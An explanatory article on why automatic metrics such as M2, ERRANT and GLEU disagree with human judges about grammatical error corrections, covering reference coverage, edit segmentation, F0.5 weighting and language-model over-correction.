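# Why automatic metrics and human judges disagree about language models' text corrections

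## What a correction task is and how outputs are tested

Grammatical error correction is the automatic detection and correction of errors in written text. *Grammatical Error Correction*, a survey by Bryant, Qorib and colleagues (2023), notes that the task also covers spelling, punctuation and word choice, despite its name. Language learners use correction systems for feedback on their essays, and Google has built one into Docs and Gmail. Researchers usually compare the systems using automatic scores called metrics. Most metrics measure how closely a system's text matches one or a few corrections that people wrote beforehand. Human judges who read the same text do not always agree with the scores.

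A faulty sentence rarely has a single right correction, which is part of the difficulty. In an essay on genetic testing, a student at the National University of Singapore argued that people ought to let their families know what a test has found. The sentence began "To put it in the nutshell" and contained the phrases "have the obligation" and "the genetic testing result". For *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, Bryant and Ng (2015) collected corrections of this essay and 49 others from ten native speakers of British English. No two of the ten corrected the student's sentence the same way, and their versions differed in three places.

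| Annotator | Opening | The duty | The result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (student) | To put it in the nutshell | have the obligation | the genetic testing result |
| 1 | To put it in a nutshell | be obliged | their genetic test results |
| 2 | In a nutshell | have an obligation | the genetic testing result |
| 3 | In summary | have the obligation | the genetic testing result |
| 4 | In a nutshell | be obligated | the genetic testing result |
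| 5 | To put it in a nutshell | be obligated | the genetic testing results |
| 6 | To put it in the nutshell | have an obligation | their genetic test results |
| 7 | To put it in a nutshell | have the obligation | the genetic testing result |
| 8 | To put it in a nutshell | be obligated | the genetic testing result |
| 9 | To put it in a nutshell | have the obligation | the genetic test result |
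| 10 | To put it in a nutshell | have the obligation | the genetic test results |

Annotator 6 left the faulty idiom alone. Bryant and Ng suggest that this person may tolerate awkward phrases more readily than the others, or may have overlooked this one in a large amount of text. The remaining differences are matters of taste. A choice in one part of the sentence hardly affects the choices in the other two, so the table's four openings, four wordings of the duty and five wordings of the result could combine into eighty different sentences.

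The *source* is the text that needs correcting, as its writer left it. The *output* is the corrected text a system returns. A *reference* is a correction that a person wrote in advance, for comparison with outputs; any of the ten rows could serve as one. An *edit* is one change to the source that replaces, inserts or deletes a stretch of text. Annotator 7 made one edit, changing "the" to "a", and annotator 1 made several.

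A *valid correction* is any grammatical version of the source that keeps its meaning, whether or not it is among the references. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (Ryu, Jo and colleagues, 2026) also requires fluency, meaning that the sentence should read naturally. Whether to require fluency depends on the purpose, since a teacher may want only the errors fixed and an editor may want smooth prose.

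### Why the source does not settle the answer

Correction is an open-ended task. A correction has to keep the meaning of the faulty sentence, which rules out almost every other English sentence but still leaves many candidates. Bryant and Ng contrast correction with part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and in which every word falls into one well-defined category.

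Often only the writer knows the information needed to choose a correction. "This books" can become "this book" or "these books", depending on how many books the writer meant. In other cases the surrounding text would show what the writer meant. "I like the ice cream" contains a superfluous article if the writer means ice cream in general, but no error if the writer is comparing two desserts. Most systems and test sets treat each sentence in isolation, so whoever corrects it cannot see this context. Dialect matters too, since changing "dreamed" to "dreamt" may suit a British text but would be wrong in an American one. Sometimes no information is missing and English allows two constructions, as when "I like kiss you" becomes "I like kissing you" or "I like to kiss you". All these examples come from the survey by Bryant, Qorib and colleagues.

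Some kinds of error leave more room for choice than others. Annotators mostly agree on how to correct noun number and subject-verb agreement, usually by adding or removing an "s", but they agree much less on word choice and word order. Even a very small correction can have more than one acceptable answer. Bryant and Ng recount an experiment in which Tetreault and Chodorow deleted one preposition from each of 200 well-formed sentences and asked two native speakers to fill the gap. The speakers' agreement was 0.7 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In many of the cases where they differed, both prepositions were acceptable.

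### How a test set is made and used

The makers of a test set collect texts, usually by language learners, and divide them into sentences, which are the sources. Annotators then correct these sentences to produce the references. A system under test receives only the sources, and a scoring program compares its outputs with the references.

The oldest test set still in wide use, CoNLL-2014, comes from a shared task, a public competition in which every team runs its system on the same unseen texts. Ng, Wu and colleagues (2014) describe the test set in *The CoNLL-2014 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction*. They had 25 students write two essays each, one on genetic testing and one on social media, for a total of 50 essays and 1,312 sentences. Two native speakers, a university lecturer and a freelance linguist, independently corrected all the essays, so each sentence has two official references.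 One marked 2,397 errors and the other 3,331.

The "nutshell" sentence belongs to this set, and the two official annotators are numbers 3 and 7 in the table above. Both kept "have the obligation". If a system returned annotator 8's version, which has "be obligated", its idiom would match a reference but its verb would match neither, even though a careful native speaker wrote that version.

BEA-2019, the test set of a later competition, is larger and more varied. It contains 4,477 sentences by 334 writers, from beginners to native speakers, with five references for each sentence (Bryant, Felice and colleagues, 2019, *The BEA-2019 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction*). The references remain private, so researchers submit their outputs to a website that returns the score.

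Both sets store the annotators' work as a list of edits, each with its position, replacement text and annotator number. In an example from the BEA-2019 organisers, the source is "This are a sentence". One annotator changes "are" to "is" and inserts "good" before "sentence", a second only changes "are" to "is", and a third changes nothing. The file therefore holds three references, one of which still contains the error. BEA-2019 credits an edit in the output only if it replaces exactly the same words with exactly the same text as an edit in the reference. If there are several references, the scorer compares the output with each one separately and uses the one that gives the best score, without combining edits from different annotators.

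For JFLEG, by contrast, Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault (2017) asked crowdworkers to make learners' sentences sound natural to a native speaker while keeping as much of the original as possible. The set has 1,511 sentences by their count (1,501 in the 2023 survey), with four references each. For 36% of the sentences, at least two of the four workers wrote the same correction. So not every source sentence is like the "nutshell" sentence, which had ten different versions, though all four corrections differed for most JFLEG sentences.

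The organisers of CoNLL-2014 knew that two references would miss good answers. After releasing the annotations, they gave the teams four days to propose alternatives, which the original annotators then judged. Three of the 13 teams did so. Adding the accepted alternatives raised every team's score. The joint team from Columbia and Illinois went from 36.79 to 45.57 points out of 100 and took first place from Cambridge, which went from 37.33 to 43.55. Ng and colleagues advised later researchers to leave the alternatives out, because the teams that had proposed them gained the most. The advice is sound as a matter of fairness between teams, but it means that the standard version of the test omits corrections its own annotators accepted.

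### Local edits and whole new sentences

This mattered less when systems changed little. A source and its correction usually share most of their words, so many older systems predicted only the changes. *CriticGEC* (2026) calls this approach edit-based. A well-known example is GECToR, which Omelianchuk and colleagues published in 2020. It tags each word of the source with an instruction to keep it, delete it, replace it with a given word, or append a given word after it. *GECToR* (2020) lists nearly five thousand basic tags, including one that turns "waiting" into "waiting for". Because one repair can make another necessary, the program applies the tags and runs the new sentence through the model again, for up to four passes in total, according to *Ensembling and Knowledge Distilling of Large Sequence Taggers for Grammatical Error Correction* (2022). Such a system cannot rewrite a sentence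 freely because it can make only the changes on its list.

Other older systems treated correction as translation from faulty into correct English. They generated a full sentence but tended to copy most of the source.

A large language model also writes the whole sentence anew, but it is much less likely to copy the original wording. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) gave six commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro, a plain instruction to fix all grammatical and spelling errors. The models over-corrected, meaning that they changed text that didn't need changing under the stated goal, here a minimal repair. They swapped synonyms and polished the style of phrases that were already sound. Karpo and Chernodub then tried a stricter prompt, with a list of admissible error types and eight worked examples, and submitted the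 sentences in batches. The share of Gemini 3.1-Pro's edits that matched a BEA-2019 reference rose by about 21 percentage points. They ran no human evaluation, so it is unclear how many of the suppressed edits were needless and how many were good but missing from the five references.

A model doesn't have one fixed answer either. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, drew eight outputs from the same model for each source and kept only the edits that recurred often enough. They assumed that necessary repairs, such as "go" to "goes", recur across samples, while stylistic changes vary. The ten annotators showed much the same pattern. Eight of them put "a" before "nutshell", but they agreed far less on the other edits.

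### Other tasks of the same kind

Text simplification also allows more than one acceptable output. "The committee postponed its decision owing to insufficient evidence" can become "The committee put off its decision because it did not have enough evidence" or "The committee needed more proof, so it waited". A reader with limited English could follow either version, though the two share few words.

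A common textbook example of a faulty Chinese sentence reads, word for word, "through this activity made me learn a lot". The writer can fix it by deleting either "through" or "made". *On the (In)Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Chinese Text Correction* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) added a manual evaluation to its automatic scores because a faulty sentence may have several reference corrections. The paper also covers Chinese spelling check, which leaves much less room for different corrections. The output must have the same number of characters as the source, so a system can only replace one character with another.

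Program repair is also open-ended, but evaluators have a better way to check the output. They can run the program on a test suite, a collection of inputs with the results that the program should give for them. Suppose a Python function should return the last item of a list but contains the faulty expression `items[len(items)]`, which points one place past the end. A programmer can replace it with `items[len(items) - 1]` or `items[-1]`. If the repairs were compared as text with a stored answer, one of them would look wrong. A test suite accepts both because it checks what the program does, though it can also pass a bad repair if no test exercises the fault.

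No program can establish that a sentence is grammatical and still means what its writer intended, so evaluators use reference corrections, metrics that compare only the source and output, or human readers. These methods can give conflicting results. In an example from Ryu and colleagues with two candidate corrections of the same source, metrics that use references give a much higher score to the one that stays close to the reference, while several metrics that don't use references score the more fluent rewrite higher.

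Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, examined 1,730 corrections by a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on learners' essays, all of which differed from the reference corrections. Two other language models compared each pair, and people decided when the two disagreed. The model's correction was judged better in 35.61% of cases, the reference better in 26.24%, and the two equally valid in 38.15%. An exact-match metric gives no credit for any of these corrections. If the judgements are right, withholding credit was justified in about a quarter of cases.

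## How edit-level precision, recall and F0.5 are computed

Most published results in grammatical error correction come from comparing edits. *GEC-METRICS* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2025) describes a software library of the field's metrics and gives a small example. The source is "He go to the school", the output is "He goes to the school", and the reference is "He goes to school". A scoring program processes these sentences in five steps.

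1. It aligns the source with the output, pairing each word with its counterpart. Here every word pairs with itself except "go", which pairs with "goes".
2. It extracts the edits. The output has one edit, "go" to "goes". The reference has two, the same change and the deletion of "the".
3. It matches the output's edits with any in the reference that replace the same words with the same text.
4. It counts a *true positive* (TP) for each match, a *false positive* (FP) for each output edit without a match, and a *false negative* (FN) for each reference edit that the output lacks. The example has one true positive, no false positives and one false negative.
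5. It adds up the three counts over all the sentences in the test set and computes one score from the totals.

*Precision* is the share of the output's edits that match the reference, and *recall* is the share of the reference's edits that the output contains. F0.5 combines them:

P = TP / (TP + FP)

R = TP / (TP + FN)

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

In the school example, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F0.5 is 0.83. The formula is a special case of the F-score, in which a parameter β sets the balance between precision and recall. The general form has 1 + β² in place of 1.25 and β² in place of 0.25, so β is 0.5 here. Setting β to 1 gives the F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally.

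Writing the formula in terms of the counts makes the weights easier to see:

F0.5 = 1.25 TP / (1.25 TP + 0.25 FN + FP)

A false positive adds 1 to the denominator of F0.5 and a false negative adds 0.25, so an unmatched edit counts four times as much against the score as a missed one. Bryant and colleagues' survey describes F0.5 as weighting precision twice as much as recall. That factor of two comes from β, which is 0.5, but the formula uses β squared, so the ratio between the two penalties is four.

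An *off-reference edit* is an edit in the output that no reference contains. It counts as a false positive even if it is valid. If it repairs an error that the reference repairs differently, the scorer also records a false negative, because the reference's repair is missing. A valid alternative repair therefore adds 1.25 to the denominator of F0.5 and nothing to the numerator.

Suppose a system's output has 4 true positives, 1 false positive and 3 false negatives. Its F0.5 is 5 / (5 + 0.75 + 1), or 0.74. If the system makes four more edits, all valid but none in the reference, the false positives rise to 5, precision falls from 0.80 to 0.44, recall stays at 0.57, and F0.5 drops to 0.47, although the text has improved. Three of the new edits might fix the three missed errors in a different way from the reference. If the reference contained all four new edits instead of its original fixes for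 those three errors, the second output would have 8 true positives, 1 false positive and no false negatives, and would score 0.91. Annotators can produce such a *targeted reference* by correcting the output instead of the source.

Pooling the counts gives heavily edited sentences more influence. For example, in a test set of two sentences, a system might make one edit in the first, matching the only reference edit, and four edits in the second, where the reference has none. The two sentence scores would average 0.5, but the pooled score is 1.25 / (1.25 + 4), or 0.24.

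### Why precision has more weight

The organisers of CoNLL-2014 introduced F0.5 to the field; earlier competitions had used F1. They argued that people will accept a grammar checker only if its corrections are accurate, and that proposing a wrong correction is worse than missing an error. A wrong correction damages text that a missed error would leave unchanged, and a learner may be unable to tell. Rozovskaya and Roth (2021), in *How Good (really) are Grammatical Error Correction Systems?*, add that F0.5 agrees better with human ratings than a score that weights precision and recall equally.

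This is a good argument for penalising wrong edits heavily. But false positives also include valid edits that are missing from the reference, and the formula penalises them just as heavily. Language models may often make such edits, as the comparison by Labib and colleagues suggests.

### How M2 extracts edits

The same change to a text can be recorded as different edits. In the Helping Our Own competition of 2011, one source sentence read "Our baseline system feeds word into PB-SMT pipeline", and a system inserted "a" before "word". The annotator had accepted the same wording but recorded it as replacing "word" with "a word". The official scorer extracted an insertion of "a", found no matching insertion in the reference and marked the system wrong.

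*Better Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (Dahlmeier and Ng, 2012) solved this problem with a scorer called MaxMatch, or M2. It divides the output's changes into edits in whichever way matches the most reference edits.

M2 starts from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the source into the output. It represents every shortest sequence of these operations as a path through a network. Each link in the network is an operation or an unchanged word, and has a weight of 1. M2 then adds longer links that combine neighbouring ones, provided the combined edit contains at most two unchanged words. The weight of a longer link is the sum of the weights of the links it combines.

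A link that matches a reference edit instead gets a weight of minus three times the number of links in the network. The network for the "feeds word" sentence has 15 links, so the matching link from "word" to "a word" has a weight of −45, while the link from "feeds word" to "feeds a word", which doesn't match, has a weight of 3. The path with the lowest total weight is therefore always the one with the most matches. If paths would otherwise tie, M2 selects the one with fewer links.

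Dahlmeier and Ng rescored the competition's entries with M2. For the best team, M2 found 155 valid edits where the official scorer had found 141, and the team's F1 rose from 21.12 to 23.00 out of 100.

M2 allows some variation in where an edit begins and ends, but the edit must still be in the same place as in the reference. One CoNLL-2014 source contains "We may in actual fact communicating with a hoax Facebook acccount", and both annotators inserted "be" before "communicating". One system wrote "We may be in actual fact communicating", which is also grammatical. *Ground Truth for Grammatical Error Correction Metrics* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2015) reports an M2 score of 0 for this output, because it contains none of the reference edits. Another system fixed the spelling of "acccount" but left the verb uncorrected and introduced a new error, "a fake accounts", and its output scored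 0.39. The human judges preferred the first output, even though it kept the misspelling.

### How ERRANT extracts edits

M2 uses the reference to divide the system's output into edits, and always chooses the division that most favours the system. *Automatic Annotation and Evaluation of Error Types for Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Felice and Briscoe, 2017) showed that this inflates scores slightly. If a system changes "is a cat" to "are a cats", M2 merges the two bad edits because only one unchanged word separates them, and counts one false positive. If one annotator recorded the change from "have eating" to "has eaten" as one edit and another recorded it as two, M2 uses the second annotator's version and counts two true positives.

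ERRANT (the ERRor ANnotation Toolkit) extracts the output's edits without using the reference. It re-extracts the reference's edits by the same method, discarding the annotators' edit boundaries. It also sorts edits into 25 main types, such as prepositions or verb tense, so a developer can see which errors a system handles well.

The extraction method comes from Felice, Bryant and Briscoe (2016), in *Automatic Extraction of Learner Errors in ESL Sentences Using Linguistically Enhanced Alignments*. Inserting or deleting a word costs 1. Replacing one word with another costs between 0 and 2, depending on how closely they are related. The cost is the sum of three parts:

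- 0 if the words share a dictionary form, otherwise 0.499
- 0 if they are the same part of speech, 0.25 if they are different kinds of content word (nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs), and 0.5 in all other cases
- the proportion of letters that differ

The alignment with the smallest edit distance tends to pair words that a person would pair. Ten rules, applied in a fixed order, then merge neighbouring operations into longer edits or keep them separate. Felice and colleagues compared the resulting edits with those annotators had marked by hand in four sets of annotations, and found F1 scores between 78 and 85.

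Switching from M2 to ERRANT changes the scores and can change the winner. With M2 and the standard references, Cambridge narrowly beat the Columbia and Illinois team at CoNLL-2014. With ERRANT and re-extracted references, Cambridge scores 34.01 and the Columbia and Illinois team scores 34.64. Bryant, Felice and Briscoe found no statistically significant difference between using the annotators' edits and the re-extracted ones, but F0.5 scores from M2 and ERRANT are still not comparable. According to ERRANT's documentation, anyone comparing a system with the BEA-2019 results should install version 2.0.0, since newer versions may give slightly different scores.

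### The same rewrite with three different scores

How a scorer splits a change into edits matters most when a system rewrites a phrase. Rozovskaya and Roth discuss a learner's sentence that begins "In addition, I think that the settings are very reallistic" and ends "and the actors had a great performance". The reference corrects the spelling to "realistic" and changes "had" to "gave". They looked at several candidate outputs from a correction system. Those in the table below all fix the spelling, which gives one true positive, and none has "gave", which gives one false negative. Only the number of false positives varies.

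| End of the output | How the scorer divides the change | FP | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the actors had great performance | one edit (deletes "a") | 1 | 0.50 |
| the actors performed very well | one edit | 1 | 0.50 |
| the actors performed very well | two edits | 2 | 0.36 |
| the actors performed very well | four edits | 4 | 0.23 |

Rozovskaya and Roth's annotator found nothing to correct in "The actors performed very well", the system's tenth choice. M2 should count the rewrite as one edit because it favors paths with fewer links, while a scorer that never merged operations would count four edits.

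ERRANT's published alignment weights and rules, applied by hand, give two edits. The alignment with the lowest total weight pairs "had" with "performed", "great" with "very" and "performance" with "well", and deletes "a". One rule separates a substitution from another that comes directly before it, so "performance" to "well" becomes a separate edit. A later rule merges the remaining operations, because they include content words, into "had a great" to "performed very". With these two edits, the score is 0.36.

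The system's first choice, "had great performance", scores 0.50 under the same rules, although the annotator still had to correct it to "had great performances". ERRANT therefore gives a higher score to the output that contains an error than to the one that doesn't.

Segmentation also affects the number of edits counted across a whole test set. Felice and colleagues applied different merging rules to one official annotator's corrections of CoNLL-2014. The corrected text was the same each time, but it contained 3,178 edits when they split every operation and 2,077 when they merged all adjacent ones. Their own rules gave 2,443. The annotator had marked 2,384, excluding edits that changed nothing.

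Edits of a single word leave little room for such differences. In NUCLE, a large collection of essays by students in Singapore, 72% of the annotated edits have at most one word on either side. The problem is therefore likely to be greater for language models that rewrite whole phrases than for older systems that mostly changed single words.

### How scorers use several references

When a sentence has several references, M2 and ERRANT both use the one that best matches the output. The documentation of M2Scorer, the program that computes M2, gives an example sentence about otters that one annotator made plural and another made singular. The output changes the verb to "are" and drops "an", but leaves "predator" in the singular. Against the plural reference, it has two true positives and one false negative. Against the singular reference, both edits are false positives and the missed change from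 "otters" to "otter" is a false negative, so the scorer uses the plural reference.

A valid correction can score too low even against the reference it matches best. Annotator 8's version of the "nutshell" sentence contains the only edit in annotator 7's reference, but it also changes the verb, which annotator 7 did not. If that change counts as one edit, the version has one true positive and one false positive, and its F0.5 is 0.56.

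Which reference counts as best can also depend on the sentences scored earlier. According to a comment in gec-metrics' *Source code for gec_metrics.metrics.errant*, the official ERRANT program adds each candidate reference's counts to the running total and keeps the reference that gives the highest overall score, a detail missing from the ERRANT paper. Suppose an output makes two edits. Reference A contains one of them and nothing else, and reference B contains both and six more. On this sentence alone, B gives the higher score, 0.63 against 0.56. But if the earlier sentences have produced 80 true positives, 5 false positives and 20 false negatives, the program would choose A, because adding A's counts gives the higher overall score. The order of the sentences can therefore affect the result slightly.

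### A single letter in sixth place

Napoles and colleagues found an early flaw in M2 by replacing every sentence of CoNLL-2014 with the letter X. M2 gave this output a precision of 0.27, a recall of 0.29 and an overall score of 0.28, enough for sixth place among 13 systems.

They traced the flaw to M2 counting the deletion of a long phrase as one edit. An output of X deletes almost everything, including the words the annotators wanted to remove. M2 can match those correct deletions one by one and merge the wrongly deleted text between them into a few long edits, so deleting thirty good words in a row can count as a single false positive. Bryant, Felice and Briscoe estimate that unnecessary words make up about a quarter of the errors in this test set, which fits the recall of 0.29.

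ERRANT's rules should prevent this trick, because they would normally merge the deletion of a whole sentence into one edit, which matches nothing in the reference.

### GLEU, which counts word sequences

Napoles and colleagues proposed GLEU (Generalized Language Evaluation Understanding), a metric that requires only corrected sentences from annotators, who don't have to mark where each edit begins and ends. It adapts BLEU, a machine translation metric that counts how many of the output's word sequences also occur in a reference.

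BLEU works poorly for correction because a source already shares most of its words with the reference. It ranked the uncorrected source second among the CoNLL-2014 entries. GLEU therefore subtracts points for sequences that the output kept from the source but that the reference lacks. The survey by Bryant and colleagues gives the revised formula that the standard software uses. For sequences of each length *n* from one to four words, the program computes:

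p<sub>n</sub> = (output sequences found in the reference − output sequences found in the source but not in the reference) / all output sequences

The GLEU score is the geometric mean of the four values, multiplied by a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference. If there are several references, the program picks one at random for each sentence, repeats this 500 times and averages the results. Adding references therefore doesn't guarantee that GLEU compares an output with the closest one.

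GLEU can give partial credit where M2 gives none. The output with "may be in actual fact communicating" scored 0 on M2 but 0.62 on GLEU, because most of its word sequences also occur in the reference. The output with the broken verb still scored slightly higher, at 0.64.

GLEU also gives the two outputs for the actors' sentence similar scores. The version ending in "performed very well" has 18 single words, counting punctuation, and 15 of them occur in the reference, so its first value is 15/18, or 0.83. The version ending in "had great performance" shares 17 of its 18 words with the reference but loses a point for keeping "had", so its first value is 16/18, or 0.89. With the longer sequences and the length penalty included, the valid rewrite scores 0.73 and the faulty output 0.74. GLEU doesn't require deciding where an edit begins, but it still gives no credit for good wording that the reference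 lacks.

Researchers usually report M2 for CoNLL-2014, ERRANT for BEA-2019 and GLEU for JFLEG. The survey attributes this largely to history, since neither ERRANT nor GLEU existed when CoNLL-2014 took place. Following this convention makes new results comparable with old ones. According to Goto and colleagues, recent work on correction systems relies heavily on ERRANT.

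## How many corrections are acceptable and how few the references contain

M2, ERRANT and GLEU give no credit for good wording that no reference contains. How often this happens depends on how many valid corrections a sentence has and how often people choose each one. Choshen and Abend (2018) estimated both in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*.

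They assume that every ungrammatical sentence has a set of valid corrections. People write some of these more often than others, so each correction *y* has a probability P(*y*), the chance that a person asked to correct the sentence would write *y*. The *coverage* of a set of references is the chance that it already contains the next correction a person writes.

Suppose that 60% of people would correct "this books" to "this book", 30% to "these books", and the rest to something else. A single reference with "this book" has a coverage of 0.6. Adding a reference with "these books" raises the coverage to 0.9, but a second annotator who also writes "this book" leaves it at 0.6.

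If *M* people write references independently, a correction with probability *p* is among them with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>M</sup>. The coverage to expect from *M* references is therefore:

expected coverage = sum over all *y* of P(*y*) × (1 − (1 − P(*y*))<sup>M</sup>)

A correction that one person in ten would write has a 19% chance of being among two references and an 88% chance of being among twenty. A correction that one person in a thousand would write has a 2% chance of being among twenty references, and it would take 693 references to raise that chance to 50%. Expected coverage therefore depends mainly on what share of the corrections people write are rare.

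### Fifty people correct the same sentence

Choshen and Abend took 52 sentences of 6 to 15 words from the CoNLL-2014 essays. They avoided long sentences because several independent errors in one sentence multiply the possible corrections, whose number then becomes hard to estimate. For each sentence they collected 50 corrections through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers were native speakers in the United States and were told to correct only what was necessary and to leave the style alone.

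One of the sentences with the most varied corrections was "Other relatives may have the same possibilities to have such kind of disease". The fifty workers produced 44 different versions. Four of them wrote "Other relatives may have the same possibilities of having such a disease", and no other version came from more than two workers. Some workers changed "possibilities" to "chance", "risk" or "likelihood", and one wrote "Relatives may also be more prone to similar diseases". If two of the fifty corrections were picked at random, one as the reference and the other as the output, they would be identical less than 1% of the time.

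When most versions in a sample occur only once, a larger sample would contain many new ones. A standard rule of thumb, the Good–Turing estimate, calculates the chance that the next version will be new by dividing the number of versions seen once by the size of the sample. Here that is 40 out of 50, or an 80% chance that the next worker would write something new. Choshen and Abend used a more elaborate program called UnseenEst, which estimates how many corrections exist at each level of probability, including those that nobody in the sample wrote. Its developers designed it to estimate how many variants a gene has, including undiscovered ones. The averages for the learners' sentences were as follows.

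| Corrections that would come from | Number per sentence | Share of what people would write |
|---|---|---|
| at least 1 person in 10 | 1.35 | 37% |
| at least 1 person in 100 | 8.72 | 58% |
| at least 1 person in 1,000 | 74.34 | 75% |
| anyone at all | 1,351.24 | 100% |

A typical sentence has one or two popular corrections, about seven that turn up regularly, and a great many rare ones. The rarest 1,277 together account for a quarter of the corrections people would write, so on average each would come from about one person in 5,000.

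The total of 1,351 is the least certain number in the table, because fifty corrections are too few to tell us much about versions that one person in 5,000 would write, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The second row shows that corrections that fewer than one person in a hundred would choose make up 42% of what people would write. Twenty references have at most an 18% chance of containing any particular one of these, so on average they cover at most about 66% of what people would write, however many rare corrections there are.

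### Whether the rare corrections are valid

To check whether corrections that only one worker in fifty wrote were mistakes, Choshen and Abend asked three annotators to judge whether the collected corrections were valid. The annotators accepted even the rarest ones 78% of the time, and how often a correction had occurred made little difference.

Some of the fifty corrections above are clearly faulty. One contains "may have be prone to", and another deletes "Other" but leaves "such kind of disease" unchanged. Even if 22% of all the estimated corrections were invalid, about 1,050 would remain for each sentence.

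A stricter definition of validity gives a lower share of valid edits. In *JELV*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count an edit as valid only if it is grammatical, keeps the meaning and makes the sentence more fluent. They used three language models in turn to judge 12,416 edits from the corrections that Bryant and Ng had collected, and the models rejected 53% of them. Under this definition, a harmless synonym that is no better than the original word is invalid, so the number of valid corrections depends on whether such needless changes count.

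### What a perfect corrector would score

Choshen and Abend then calculated the score of an imaginary system that is always right. It corrects each sentence as a randomly chosen person would, so its outputs come from the same distribution as the references.

The simplest metric is exact-match accuracy, the share of outputs that are identical to a reference. For the perfect corrector, this equals expected coverage, which is only about 0.5 with twenty references. One more reference would add 0.004, and by the same estimates, even a hundred references could not raise it above about 0.77. A system that is right 80% of the time would score 80% of these values.

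F0.5 gives credit for individual edits, so it should be less strict. To estimate the perfect corrector's F0.5, Choshen and Abend simulated test sets the size of CoNLL-2014, in which 136 sentences need no correction, and scored the corrector with M2. With two references, as in CoNLL-2014, its F0.5 was 0.42. GLEU scores were about two points higher on a 100-point scale.

All these scores level off as references are added. The estimated distribution suggests that this happens because a new reference usually either repeats a popular correction or adds one of the many rare ones, and neither raises coverage much. Earlier researchers who saw GLEU level off assumed instead that the references by then covered most of what people would write.

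The simulated "perfect" system draws from everything the workers wrote, including the corrections that the annotators rejected, so it is closer to a typical native speaker than to an infallible one. Even so, a metric that scores such a speaker's work at 0.42 out of 1 is hard to interpret as a measure of quality.

Much of the disagreement is about where to correct. In a looser version of the accuracy test, an output counted as right if it changed the same words as a reference, whatever it changed them to. The perfect corrector still scored only 0.54 with ten references. Bryant and Ng cite an earlier experiment in which three raters judged only whether each of 200 sentences was correct. The kappa agreement between pairs of raters was 0.16, 0.23 and 0.40.

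Text simplifications vary even more than grammatical corrections. Choshen and Abend collected 2,500 simplifications of 47 sentences and estimated that each sentence has 2,636 possible versions. Versions that at least one person in a hundred would write account for only 14% of the simplifications people produce, compared with 58% for grammatical correction. Of the 150 simplifications collected for one sentence, 126 occurred only once.

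### Ten annotators scored against one another

Bryant and Ng had already measured how people score, using the ten annotators who corrected the 50 CoNLL-2014 essays. They treated each annotator in turn as a system and used M2 to score that person's corrections against those of the others. They did this for every possible choice of one to nine reference annotators and averaged the results. They also scored the three best systems from the 2014 competition this way, including Cambridge's winning entry.

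| References | Average human F0.5 | Cambridge F0.5 | Cambridge as a share of human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.91 | 28.22 | 61.46% |
| 2 | 56.68 | 37.77 | 66.64% |
| 3 | 61.83 | 42.68 | 69.03% |
| 5 | 67.33 | 48.17 | 71.54% |
| 7 | 70.45 | 51.34 | 72.87% |
| 9 | 72.58 | 53.47 | 73.67% |

A native speaker's corrections get less than half the maximum score when scored against those of one other native speaker, and still less than three quarters when scored against nine references. The gain from each added reference shrinks, from almost 11 points for the second to one point for the ninth. Each set of references took an annotator about 37 hours to produce, at about 45 minutes per essay.

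The annotators disagreed about what needed correcting. In the same essays, the most active annotator made 5,560 edits and the least active made 2,391. When measured against a single annotator's reference, the Cambridge system scored between 23.67 and 30.70, depending on the annotator. The lowest and highest scores came from the references written by the competition's two official annotators.

Bryant and Ng's 56.68 for two references is well above the simulated perfect corrector's 42. The two studies used different people and instructions. Bryant and Ng's annotators, many with a background in teaching or proofreading, marked the shortest faulty stretch of text and gave it an error category. The crowdworkers retyped whole sentences, which probably encouraged them to change more. The probability of a correction therefore depends on the instructions as well as the sentence.

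The same low agreement appears in Russian. Palma Gomez and Rozovskaya (2024), in *Multi-Reference Benchmarks for Russian Grammatical Error Correction*, added two references to each of 7,444 learner sentences that previously had one. In the larger of their two test sets, one annotator scored against another got between 42.2 and 51.3, close to the English figure of 45.91. Using all three references raised their best system's score from 53.2 to 64.8. They suggest, citing Bryant and Ng, that three references may be enough, because each further one adds less. But the shrinking gains don't mean that few valid corrections are missing.

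### Dividing a system's score by the human score

If a person can't score 100, it seems unfair to expect a machine to do so. Bryant and Ng therefore proposed *ratio scoring*, which divides a system's F0.5 by the average human F0.5 with the same number of references. Against nine references, the Cambridge system scored 53.47 and humans averaged 72.58, which gives a ratio of 73.67%. They concluded that the system performed about 73% as reliably as a person.

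Choshen and Abend agree that a human correction deserves a perfect score, but they argue that division can't repair the metric because missing references don't lower every score by the same factor. The loss depends on which errors a system tries to correct.

Suppose a text has five errors in noun number and five in word choice, and one reference corrects all ten. A valid correction matches the reference 90% of the time for noun number, but only 30% of the time for word choice. A person who validly corrects all ten errors can expect 6 true positives, 4 false positives and 4 false negatives, which gives an F0.5 of 0.60. A system that corrects only the noun numbers can expect 4.5 true positives, 0.5 false positives and 5.5 false negatives, for an F0.5 of 0.75. Ratio scoring would then rate the system at 125% of human performance, although it left half the errors in the text. (The same arithmetic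 rewards developers for leaving difficult errors alone.)

Bryant and Ng's own results support the same conclusion. As references are added, the ratio rises from 61% to 74% for Cambridge and by at least 12 points for each of the other two systems. If missing references lowered all scores by the same factor, the ratio would not change.

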